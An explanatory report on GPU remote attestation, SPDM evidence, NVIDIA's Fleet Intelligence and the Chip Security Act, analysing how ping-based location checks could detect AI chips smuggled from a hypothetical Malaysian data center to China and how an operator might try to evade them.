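# Remote attestation and fleet management in data-center GPUs, and their use for location verification

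## GPUs, their management channels and the proposal to use them for location checks

In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and software so that someone elsewhere can check both. Data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips companies use to train and run large AI models) can produce such statements. A customer who rents a GPU can use them to confirm that the chip is genuine and that its firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, is the version its maker published. Fleet management is the routine work of monitoring and controlling thousands of these chips at once, through both programs on the servers and small separate controllers.

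Engineers built remote attestation and fleet management for ordinary commercial reasons. Governments and NVIDIA, the leading supplier of the chips, now want to use them to show which country a chip is in, because US export rules bar sales of the most advanced chips to China and smugglers take them there anyway. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (firms that mainly rent out GPUs) to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the service will now let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry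 and Security, is the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

### A fleet in Johor

The rest of this report uses one invented example. An operator owns 10,000 GPUs and declares that all of them are in a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. With eight GPUs per server, a common arrangement, the operator has 1,250 servers. Officials in Washington worry that some of the GPUs are really in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away.

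The researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor that legally imported the chips into Malaysia or another third country. Someone then relabels the chips and ships them to China, sometimes in lots of 10,000. More recently, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center had servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had first shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer, whom *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* does not name.

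### Inside a GPU server

A server in Johor contains one or two ordinary processors besides its GPUs. These processors run the server's operating system, usually some version of Linux, and the server in this role is called the host. Programs on the host reach a GPU through the driver, software from the GPU's maker that passes work and queries to the chip. The operator has administrator rights on the host ("root" on Linux) and can therefore replace or modify nearly anything that runs there.

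The GPU itself is harder to interfere with. A small security processor alongside the arithmetic units checks the firmware when the chip starts and records measurements of it. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file it was computed from changes at all. The chip also holds a secret signing key. That key and the hardware around it are called the root of trust, because anything the chip signs can be trusted only as far as they can. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to NVIDIA's public documents, the key is on the silicon die, and that extracting it would take highly specialised tools.

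The server board also carries a much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor and firmware and usually its own network port, and it keeps running on standby power when the server is off. A technician in another building can use it to restart a crashed server, read temperature sensors or install a new operating system.

Each server therefore connects to two networks. The host's network cards connect to the data network, which carries customers' traffic and normally has some route to the internet. The BMC's port connects to a management network, which careful operators isolate from the internet. Management through software on the host is called "in-band". Management through the BMC and its network is called "out-of-band" and works without the host's operating system.

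A GPU ordinarily has no internet address of its own. The host receives messages from outside and hands them to the driver, or, in many designs, the BMC passes them to the GPU over a slow service connection on the board. Replies leave the same way. Whichever channel a location check uses, its messages therefore pass through the operator's equipment in both directions, although the check is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator's word.

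### Signed statements and who checks them

The standard names for the parties in remote attestation come from the Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the device that makes statements about itself, and its signed material is the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to release data to the device. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to sign honestly, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that good firmware should produce.

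Evidence relies on digital signatures. The device has a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and computes a signature from that key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't create a new one from that key alone. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

The verifier still needs to know whose public key it has. It learns this from a certificate, a short file, signed by an authority, which states that the key belongs to a particular device. A higher authority may certify that authority's key, and so on up to a root certificate, which the verifier obtained beforehand and accepts without further proof. For a GPU, the root certificate is the manufacturer's.

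An attacker could record a device's valid response and replay it later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the device includes the nonce in what it signs. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the signature must be newer than the request. However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device can measure something at start-up and sign the measurement much later, so a fresh signature on a GPU's firmware record may cover a measurement that is weeks old.

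Fleet Intelligence fits this scheme closely. As NVIDIA describes the service, a program on the host obtains evidence from the GPU and sends it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference integrity manifests (RIMs), the vendor's signed lists of expected measurements, and returns a pass or a fail. In the Johor case the roles would fall out like this:

| Role | What the party does | In Johor |
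|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence | Each GPU |
| Endorser | Certifies the attester's keys | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Publishes expected measurements | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Appraises evidence and issues a result | NVIDIA's attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | BIS, NVIDIA's compliance staff or the operator |

The architecture allows one company to fill several rows. But a BIS official who accepts a pass from this arrangement should know that they are relying on NVIDIA at every step except the last.

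The official should also know how the result arrived. In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the attester's side gets a result from the verifier and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Customers who use a tool to prepare for an audit will probably follow something like the passport model. That is workable if the verifier signs its results and the auditor checks the signature and date, but much less workable if the auditor accepts a screenshot of a dashboard.

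A pass also covers only the GPU's identity and firmware, not what the server around it is running. A manufacturer's certificate doesn't show that the chip is one of the operator's 10,000. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network. A check that admits every healthy laptop of the same make wouldn't be enough. For the same reason, the check at Johor needs a list of the 10,000 GPUs' identities.

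### Telemetry and management are different things

Telemetry means readings that software reports, such as temperature, power draw, memory errors and how busy each chip is. The Fleet Intelligence program streams these readings to NVIDIA's cloud and also handles attestation. The source code of the *fleet intelligence agent* keeps attestation, enrollment and data export in neighbouring packages. Ordinary telemetry should not be confused with attestation, though, because the GPU does not sign it. Encryption protects the readings from eavesdroppers in transit, but an administrator can still change them on the host before they are sent.

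The RFC's definition allows evidence to include telemetry, so the distinction between the two is not entirely sharp. The sensible reading is that a temperature becomes evidence when a protected part of the device collects it and either signs it or sends it over a channel whose keys that part controls. If a host program reads the temperature and forwards it, it is a report from the host.

The difference matters for an audit because NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but attests only the last two. If the operator in Johor had bought Hopper chips, the dashboard could show a full inventory with healthy temperatures even though no GPU had signed anything for the service. The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", which are sets of nodes that the customer enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Going by that description, the zone name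 "Johor" would be a label from enrollment and not a measured location, although it could be mistaken for one.

Management, in the strict sense, means giving commands that change a machine, such as resetting a GPU, capping its power, installing firmware or switching off the server. The ability to give these commands is called write authority, and a BMC normally has a great deal of it. NVIDIA states that its host program is read-only and makes no changes to the host's configuration, and it publishes the code so that customers can check. But installing or upgrading the program requires root rights, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* instructions. The read-only claim therefore applies to a given version of the code, and an operator has to check it again for the next version.

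### Timing a signed reply

None of this provides a location, and the GPU cannot determine its own. Satellite positioning is unreliable for this purpose because the signals often fail to get through data-center walls and attackers can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the equipment to fake them costs about $200.

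The proposal is to time the signed reply instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the GPU a nonce, which the GPU signs and returns. The landmark server records the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a limit on how far away the GPU can be, called its distance bound. For example, if a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply within five milliseconds, the GPU that signed it cannot be in Shenzhen, since light in optical fibre needs about 26 milliseconds to get there and back. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has already worked on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for verifying their location.

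IAPS classes this as a kind of remote attestation, but only half of it is. The signature establishes which GPU answered, and the nonce prevents an accomplice near Singapore from storing answers in advance and returning them quickly. The distance estimate comes from the response time measured by the landmark server, and the GPU signs no claim about it. NVIDIA also appears to combine attestation with timing. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional software update, then unreleased, that uses the GPUs' security features. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* adds that the software infers location from attestation data and from delays in the chips' communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's introduction to Fleet Intelligence covers inventory, health checks and integrity checks but does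 not mention timing, so it is unclear how the released service determines location.

Reply times can show that a GPU is nearby, but not that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a hostile host can add delay but cannot reduce it below the physical minimum. Suppose 9,600 of the operator's GPUs answer checks from Singapore quickly and 400 answer slowly or not at all. If their signatures are sound, the 9,600 are near Singapore. The 400 may be in Shenzhen, behind a congested line in Johor, or switched off for repair. Even the quick replies don't establish that the GPUs are in Malaysia, because a circle around Singapore wide enough to include Johor also includes Singapore itself and some Indonesian islands. The method also works only after someone has installed and connected the chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that a GPU in a crate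 or a warehouse cannot answer, so diversion in transit goes unnoticed until a chip fails to arrive.

### Two meanings of "safely"

Whether these channels can safely carry location checks is really two questions, and people who ask one often forget the other.

One problem is that a relying party may not be able to trust the answer to a location check. The operator, or whoever has the missing GPUs, may physically hold the chips and have a lot of money at stake. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with the hardware could extract the keys on which ping-based checks depend. Somebody with a key from a GPU in Shenzhen could use it to sign replies from a laptop in Johor, and the timing would be consistent with a GPU in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the measurements directly.

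Adding a location check could also make the management channel less secure. Birkholz and colleagues require that adding attestation to an existing protocol not degrade the security of the systems involved. This requirement is easy to violate. If engineers in Johor open the management network so that a server in Singapore can reach the GPUs through their BMCs, an intruder on that server may find a path to controllers that can switch off all 1,250 machines. Even a read-only channel can help an attacker, because the evidence includes firmware versions, which show which machines have outdated firmware.

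Fear that chips could be controlled remotely has already shaped the politics. Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips after the tracking bill appeared, and the company replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. As Transformer points out, timing a reply requires neither. The landmark server needs a signature and a clock, but it doesn't need permission to write to the chip. Some of the proposal's supporters want to go further. IAPS suggests that regulators might one day remotely throttle or lock chips found in restricted places. A channel that could do so would be a far more attractive target for attackers than one that only times replies.

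## Deciding what a location check must show, to whom and against whom

Congress has backed away from the idea of remotely throttling or locking chips, at least for now. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025 as H.R. 3447, and the Senate has a companion bill, S. 1705. The original House text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and ordered it to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Critics, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, took this to include a kill switch.

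A revised version from 28 June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), omits that study. It differs from the original in several other ways that matter for designing a check.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Under the June text, the Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". A destination of concern is any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names. The requirement would apply only to products for data centers, and chips inside the United States would be exempt.

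The definition of a mechanism is loose. Any of these would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them or from another entity the Secretary considers reliable
- "ping-based location verification", which is the timed exchange with a landmark server
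- any other mechanism or combination that the Secretary thinks can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

A company's "attestation" in this list is a written assurance from people. It has nothing to do with the signed statements that GPUs produce.

The Secretary picks among these methods and may choose differently for different regions and companies. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill too narrowly, as requiring chipmakers to track their processors. An in-person inspection could satisfy the June text, so the Act could become law without anyone ever using response times to check the location of chips in Johor.

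Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause stops officials from citing the Act as an order to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid NVIDIA to build one, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export-control law. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, goes further than the wording when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.

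Another clause in the same list stops officials from reading the Act as requiring location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. A compulsory check would therefore have to work with the keys and security processors that GPUs already contain.

The rules for a GPU that doesn't respond have changed from one version of the bill to the next. The original bill required licence holders to report only "credible information" that a chip had gone astray or been tampered with. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would require companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the final rule "may" include such a duty. The March wording is much harder on smugglers, because someone has to account for every GPU that stops responding. But a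 broken network card could also trigger a report to the government, so both versions allow reasonable time for repairs.

If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the first requirement would take effect by about December 2027. Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. The Secretary may waive any of these requirements on competitiveness and national-security grounds, with 30 days' notice to Congress.

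### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* reports a 42-0 vote. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. By mid-July the bill was due to go into the Senate's main package of amendments, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), but the Senate had not managed to open debate on its defense bill.

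In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final package. Her unnamed sources said the bill had changed minimally. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century. The package's text was not yet public, so the final clauses may differ from those of June.

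### NVIDIA's own requirement

NVIDIA acted before the law required it to. It requires neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, and it said on 30 November that it would also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure that chips remain in their authorized locations, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Martin quotes the stated purpose as combating "possible smuggling and diversion".

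NVIDIA's announcement gave no start date and did not explain how the company would establish location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also disclosed no penalties for providers that fail to comply, as TechRadar noted in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server telemetry and communication delays, but only the delays would constrain a dishonest operator.

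The scope is a bigger problem. The operator in Johor would have to enroll, but a shell company or distributor with a warehouse nearby apparently would not, because a company that only resells servers isn't a neocloud.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Scott opened by asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he had counted every chip belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, because some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. After the hearing, Eastland reported, NVIDIA issued a statement promoting its "new piece of technology", although Fleet Intelligence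 dates from 2025.

Whatever the truth about Megaspeed, a count shows only where the chips were on the day somebody counted them. If the buyer can ship them out the following week, the count has to be repeated or replaced with continuous monitoring.

### Who relies on the answer, and for what claim

BIS is the obvious relying party, but a location check would also change NVIDIA's legal position. Avellar and Grunewald explain that chip designers and server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Red flags create a duty to inquire, and exporters may not deliberately avoid learning about them. A failed location check would presumably be such a red flag. A company that sells the chips, runs the checks and sets the threshold for failure therefore has some reason to make it lenient. BIS would do better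 to set the threshold itself and ask for the measured times and signed replies behind each pass.

The parties also want different claims verified. Suppose the operator moves 400 GPUs from Johor to Singapore without telling anyone. Under the June text, the move would not be a diversion to a destination of concern. Under the original bill, a licence holder who learned of the move would have had to report it, because the chips would no longer be at the location in the licence application. The move would also break NVIDIA's condition that chips stay in authorized locations. Warren told reporters that exported chips should be tagged "so we can tell what country" they go to, which is stricter than the June text but looser than a check on a particular building.

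These claims need very different precision. An engineer told to "verify location" should ask which claim the regulator means before choosing a method.

None of the claims covers who uses the chips. A Chinese company could rent all 10,000 GPUs over the internet while the chips stayed in Johor. The Commerce Department addressed this with a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

### Feasibility and cost

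In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

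Foster's account is one supporter's memory of unrecorded conversations, so it is weak evidence on its own. But less than three weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it would require a tool that verifies location, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that location verification is "infeasible". That claim was also odd because the bill accepts ordinary inspections. The claim that verification is "untested" has held up better, because a prototype on one type of chip and a product with an undisclosed method don't show how well a check works against an operator who is trying to defeat it.

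The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that ping-based checks were the cheapest option. Infobae, summarising MIT Technology Review's article, adds that they are the hardest to evade. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts their precision at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

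Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Spread over only the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers, the network would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year, which is very little for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The cost is low because one landmark server can time replies from many data centers, whereas an inspector has to travel to each one.

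Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective too, but operators can stage them. As an example, Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men's scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection. Rehman adds that the "periodic" inspections the Act allows needn't be unannounced, so an operator may have time to stage them.

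A less familiar option is the random return request, in which BIS would name a few GPUs by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This works even for chips that are switched off, and the short deadline makes it difficult to fetch one from another country. Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining the methods, using timing as the continuous first check and video or physical inspections when something looks wrong. That seems right, because the ways of cheating them have little in common. A fake server with a convincing sticker can't sign a nonce, and an extracted key doesn't help an operator who has to hand over the chip.

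### Three adversaries

Security engineers judge a tool against a specific adversary with stated goals and powers. Attestation and fleet management developed in response to two such adversaries, both unlike a smuggler.

In the first case, the operator in Johor is honest and an outsider is trying to break in. The operator wants the defences to work, and encrypted telemetry, an isolated management network and firmware measurements all help. The operator's administrator rights on every host do no harm, because these tools protect the operator. When a GPU fails a check, the staff take it out of service and find out why.

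Now suppose that a tenant has rented GPUs to run a valuable model and fears that the operator will copy it. Many recent GPUs offer a confidential-computing mode, which protects a tenant's data from the software of the machine's operator. The tenant asks for attestation first and sends the model only if the evidence is good. The operator controls the host and the network but gains nothing by blocking the exchange, because the tenant won't send the model without a valid reply. The tenant also has little reason to care where the GPU is, and a genuine GPU in Shenzhen with the right firmware and the right mode switched on could pass the same test.

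An operator that has moved the chips has different aims and far more room to act. It wants BIS to believe that 400 absent GPUs are in Johor, or at least to be unable to rule it out, which doesn't require reading anything inside the GPUs or changing their firmware. The operator controls the host, so it can stop the Fleet Intelligence program or feed it invented temperatures. It also controls the network, so it can delay messages, or forward a challenge to Shenzhen and return a genuine signature. It can use its control of the power supply to switch GPUs off and report them as under repair. It also has the chips themselves, and as much time as it needs to try to extract their keys in a laboratory.

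| | Outsider against an honest operator | Operator spying on a tenant | Operator who moved the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Break in, steal or disrupt | Read the tenant's data | Hide where the chips are |
| Host, network and power | Controlled by the defender | Controlled by the adversary | Controlled by the adversary |
| Main existing defence | Encryption, isolated networks, firmware checks | Confidential-computing mode and attestation | None designed for the purpose |
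| Effect of a missing reply | The operator investigates | The tenant withholds the data | The adversary may benefit |

The last row of the table shows why a tool that protects tenants well can still be a poor location check. If a GPU doesn't respond, a tenant can withhold data from it. A regulator needs something comparable to withhold, and the obvious candidate is the next shipment. If NVIDIA or BIS refused to approve new sales until the operator had accounted for every GPU that didn't respond, the operator would have a reason to keep its GPUs responding. Without a consequence of that sort, an operator with something to hide would do best to let checks on the missing chips go unanswered.

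If the GPU's root of trust is sound, this operator still can't produce the chip's signatures without its key or send data faster than light. A location check has to rely on those two limits and treat everything else from the data center as an unverified claim by the operator.

### Requirements for the fleet in Johor

The following requirements assume that BIS relies on the result, that the adversary is an operator who has moved some of the 10,000 GPUs, and that the check must verify the June text's claim that none of them is in China.

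1. Each reply must have a unique identity, which means that it comes from one particular GPU on a list of the 10,000. The list should come from sales and export records, because an operator who writes it could leave out the 400 that are missing. It also needs upkeep. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center in which staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate the operator would swap about 45 GPUs annually, and each swap would have to appear on the list. The June text allows the Secretary to keep a record of chips, locations and end users but doesn't oblige anyone to.

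2. Each reply must be fresh, and the checks must recur at times the operator can't predict. A nonce ensures freshness but reveals nothing about where the GPU will be the following day. If checks always fell on the first of the month, the operator could fly 50 servers back from Shenzhen for the occasion. Several checks a week at random times would make that impractical, and the extra messages cost almost nothing.

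3. The check needs enough precision to exclude China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A distance bound of 1,000 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore would therefore be enough, and light in fibre covers that distance and back in about ten milliseconds. CSET's best case of 32 kilometres is far better than this. However, it still couldn't separate Johor from Singapore, so BIS would need inspectors or return requests to verify that a GPU is in Malaysia.

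4. The checks must cover the whole fleet. A sample would find a large theft easily. With 400 GPUs missing, a random sample of 75 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. With only eight missing, one server's worth, the sample would have to be about 3,100 for the same chance. Timed checks are cheap enough to run on all 10,000 GPUs, and return requests can then concentrate on the doubtful ones. Any Hopper chips in the fleet would need separate arrangements, because Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest them.

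5. BIS must state how much error it will tolerate, with separate limits for wrong passes and for false alarms. A GPU in China should never pass unless somebody has stolen its key or taken over a landmark server, so the distance limit should come from physics and not from typical network speeds. False alarms will be common. If 1 per cent of honest GPUs failed to answer on an average day, 100 would be silent every day. A fixed allowance of 100 would be a mistake, because the operator could move 100 GPUs and stay within it permanently. It is safer to put the limit on time, for example by requiring each GPU to pass at least once in any 14 days. Most congestion and maintenance would clear up within that period. The supercomputing center's replacement rate suggests about two dead GPUs a fortnight, perhaps more with newer chips, and the operator could be required to hand those over for inspection.

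## Obtaining and checking a GPU's attestation

Two of the requirements for Johor, that each reply come from one known GPU and that it be fresh, depend on attestation. To check one Blackwell GPU there, BIS would have to send the chip a random number, get a signature back, and work out what the signature proves.

NVIDIA documents the outer steps of this process for developers but says much less about what happens inside the chip. The fullest independent account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a Hopper chip, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

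### Sending the nonce to the chip

BIS starts by generating a nonce of 32 random bytes, which nobody can guess because it has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service takes the nonce as 64 hexadecimal characters, according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*.

BIS then sends the nonce to the operator, because the GPU has no internet address of its own. Someone runs NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvattest, on the server and gives it the nonce. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* guide for one way of collecting evidence says that this method needs root access on the host, and advises users to supply a nonce in production. The tool also runs without a nonce, but BIS could not tell from the resulting evidence when the GPU signed it.

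A developer traced the rest of the route in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The tool calls the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which passes the request to the driver. The driver requests signed measurements from the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor inside the GPU. Modified software on the host could drop the request or change the nonce, but BIS would receive no reply or a reply with the wrong nonce.

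### The SPDM protocol

The driver and the GPU communicate using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computer hardware, publishes it so that one component in a machine can check another, whoever made them. The side that asks is the requester, and the side that answers is the responder. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. The two sides agree on a version of the protocol and on the cryptographic algorithms they will use.
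2. The requester fetches the responder's certificates.
3. The requester sends a nonce and asks for signed measurements.
4. The responder returns the measurements, a random number of its own, and a signature that covers both the request and the reply.

The two sides can also agree on secret keys and encrypt their later messages. In confidential-computing mode, NVIDIA's driver does this while starting up the GPU.

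The signature covers the request, so a verifier needs the request to check it. NVIDIA's *Releases* notes for the remote service specify that the evidence must contain both the request and the response. The evidence in NVIDIA's sample output begins with a request. Its first characters, "EeAB", decode to the bytes 11, E0 and 01. In SPDM, 11 means version 1.1 of the protocol, E0 is the code for a measurement request, and 01 means that a signature is requested.

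SPDM doesn't depend on the host's operating system. NVIDIA's documentation for network hardware describes SPDM messages passing between a device and the server's BMC. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists network cards and switch chips that support this over the Management Component Transport Protocol, which small controllers on a server board use to exchange messages. A BMC might therefore be able to request a GPU's attestation without involving the host. But these documents cover network parts, so a designer should confirm with NVIDIA that the particular GPU server supports this.

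### What the evidence contains

The tool returns one record per GPU. The sample below is for a Hopper chip and comes from NVIDIA's documentation of nvattest.

| Field | Sample value | Contents | Protected by a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 1.0 | Format of the record | No |
| arch | HOPPER | Chip generation | No |
| nonce | 123… | Copy of the nonce | Not here, but the evidence field has a signed copy |
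| vbios_version | 96.00.00.00.01 | Version of the firmware stored on the card | Not here, but the evidence field identifies it |
| driver_version | 575.03 | Version of the driver package | Not here, but the evidence field identifies it |
| evidence | EeAB… | SPDM request and response | Yes, by the GPU |
| certificate | LS0t… | Certificates for the GPU's keys | Yes, by the GPU and NVIDIA |

An operator could change any of the first five fields in a text editor. A verifier should therefore take the nonce and versions from the signed report and use the outer copies only as labels.

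Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in the H100's report. Each has a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The report has no field for the GPU's location.

### The keys inside the GPU

Each GPU's identity begins with a secret that NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacturing. Fuses are tiny circuit elements that can be set only once. Gu and colleagues call this secret the Device Identity Key and describe it as unique to the chip and unchangeable. They report that only a security processor called SEC2 can read it, so neither the driver nor an administrator on the host can obtain a copy.

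At start-up, the GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation keys. It uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the new public key, and the new private key to sign its reports. NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField-3, a processor for network cards, calls a similar arrangement DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). BlueField-3 also generates some of its certificates during start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

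The attestation key is tied to the firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. Malicious firmware, if someone managed to load it, could not simply reuse the genuine version's key. But an ordinary update to the measured firmware would also change the key. BIS's list of the 10,000 GPUs should therefore record each GPU's permanent device identity. If it recorded attestation keys instead, a routine update could leave the whole fleet no longer matching the list.

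The measurements also depend on the GPU starting up with firmware that hasn't been tampered with. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, and the chip checks each signature before it runs the code. On the H100, the checks begin with the Foundation Security Processor or, on some boards, with a separate Microchip controller that checks that processor's firmware. They then continue to the GSP and SEC2. This process, called secure boot, is meant to stop the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign.

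Outsiders can't confirm much about how the GPU produces its attestation. NVIDIA attributed attestation to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk, but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues think the evidence favours SEC2, though they couldn't observe the handover between the processors. They argue that the difference doesn't matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It could still affect how long the chip takes to sign, which matters when timing is used to verify location.

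A regulator should also ask NVIDIA how the fused secret gets into the chip. If the chip generates the secret itself and never releases it, nobody at the factory can copy it. If factory equipment generates the secret and writes it into the fuses, the security of every later signature depends partly on whether that equipment kept a copy. Gu and colleagues' account of burned-in fuses is compatible with either method.

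### Certificates and revocation

BIS now has a signature and needs to establish whose key made it. For the H100, Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates:

- the attestation certificate, for the key that signed the report
- the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual GPU
- the provisioner certificate, for the NVIDIA authority that certifies device identities
- the model certificate, which links the provisioner to the root
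- the root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself

The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver supplies the others. The operator could tamper with the driver but would gain nothing by substituting certificates, because the verifier discards the root that arrives with the evidence and uses its own copy. A forged chain would therefore end at a key the verifier doesn't trust. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report.

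NVIDIA may have revoked a correctly signed certificate, for example because someone stole the key. The verifier checks for this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). It sends the certificate's serial number to an NVIDIA server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The request includes its own nonce so that nobody on the network can replay an earlier "good" answer.

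This service matters more than usual because the GPU certificates effectively never expire. Intel (2026) published a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the certificate chain behind each report is valid until 31 December 9999. This long validity suits hardware with no fixed retirement date, but a stolen key would also work until NVIDIA revoked its certificate or BIS removed the GPU from its list, and either step requires somebody to notice the theft.

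### Comparing measurements with the RIM

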